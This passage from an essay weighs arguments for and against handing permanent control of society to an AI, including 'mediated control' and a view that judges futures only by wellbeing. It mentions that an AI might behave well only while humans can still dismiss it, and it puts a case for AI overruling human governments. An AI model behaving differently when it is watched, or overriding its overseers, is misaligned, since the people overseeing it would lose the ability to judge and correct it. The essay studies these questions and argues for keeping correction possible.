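A handover could also prevent a government from overruling an AI to start a war, which delegating tasks cannot do. If people really had built a wise and benevolent AI, the humans who could overrule it might be the most dangerous part of the arrangement. The charter's founders reasoned in much the same way about demagogues.

Teslo doubts that anybody could ever establish that an AI was benevolent enough to meet this condition. With cars, engineers can count crashes over millions of journeys, and a city can ban a car that turns out to be dangerous. Humanity, however, would hand over its future only once, with no earlier cases to learn from. Trials in small areas of government would provide some evidence, particularly if each trial ended automatically unless people renewed it. But an AI might behave well only while people could still dismiss it, and no trial that people can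 cancel would reveal this.

*A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) proposes a compromise called "mediated control". Advanced AI would produce algorithms for running society's critical processes instead of running them itself. This seems safer, because people can test a fixed algorithm at their own pace and keep the old one in case the new one fails. They would still need a way to check algorithms they could not have written.

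A third view is that control matters only as a means, and we should judge a future by how well people's lives go in it. On this view, the open future is not automatically better than the charter. If the fifteenth generation used its freedom to start a nuclear war, most people would have been better off under the founders' machines. This view also explains why few of us would regret a cruel dictator's loss of control. Most people today have almost no influence over the course of civilisation, yet many of them live happily.

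But it is hard to judge how well people's lives are going if the machines in charge also shape what people enjoy. A population that had learned to be content with very little would report that everything was fine. Many people also think that having some say over their society is part of a good life, not just a means to one. Mills notes Elon Musk's expectation that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors", a life few parents would want for their children even if it were an excellent one.

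Supporters of these views agree more about the present than they tend to suggest. Nobody can yet show that an AI would govern well for centuries, so Alexander's condition is not met, and someone who cares only about how well lives go should want to be able to correct mistakes. If the evidence became very strong, a defender of permanent human control would still refuse to hand it over, and would have to accept that some people would die as a result.

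Burnham's word "always" creates a problem, because a rule that humans must always keep control would itself be an unamendable charter if nobody could ever repeal it. It would stop a later and wiser generation from choosing a handover. The best defence is that this rule removes only one option and protects all the others, like the rule that keeps the future open. A handover has no such defence. Even if everyone alive voted for it, they could consent only for themselves, and later generations would have to live with the result without a vote. People already make choices that later generations cannot undo, such as driving species to extinction, but those generations can at least decide how to respond.
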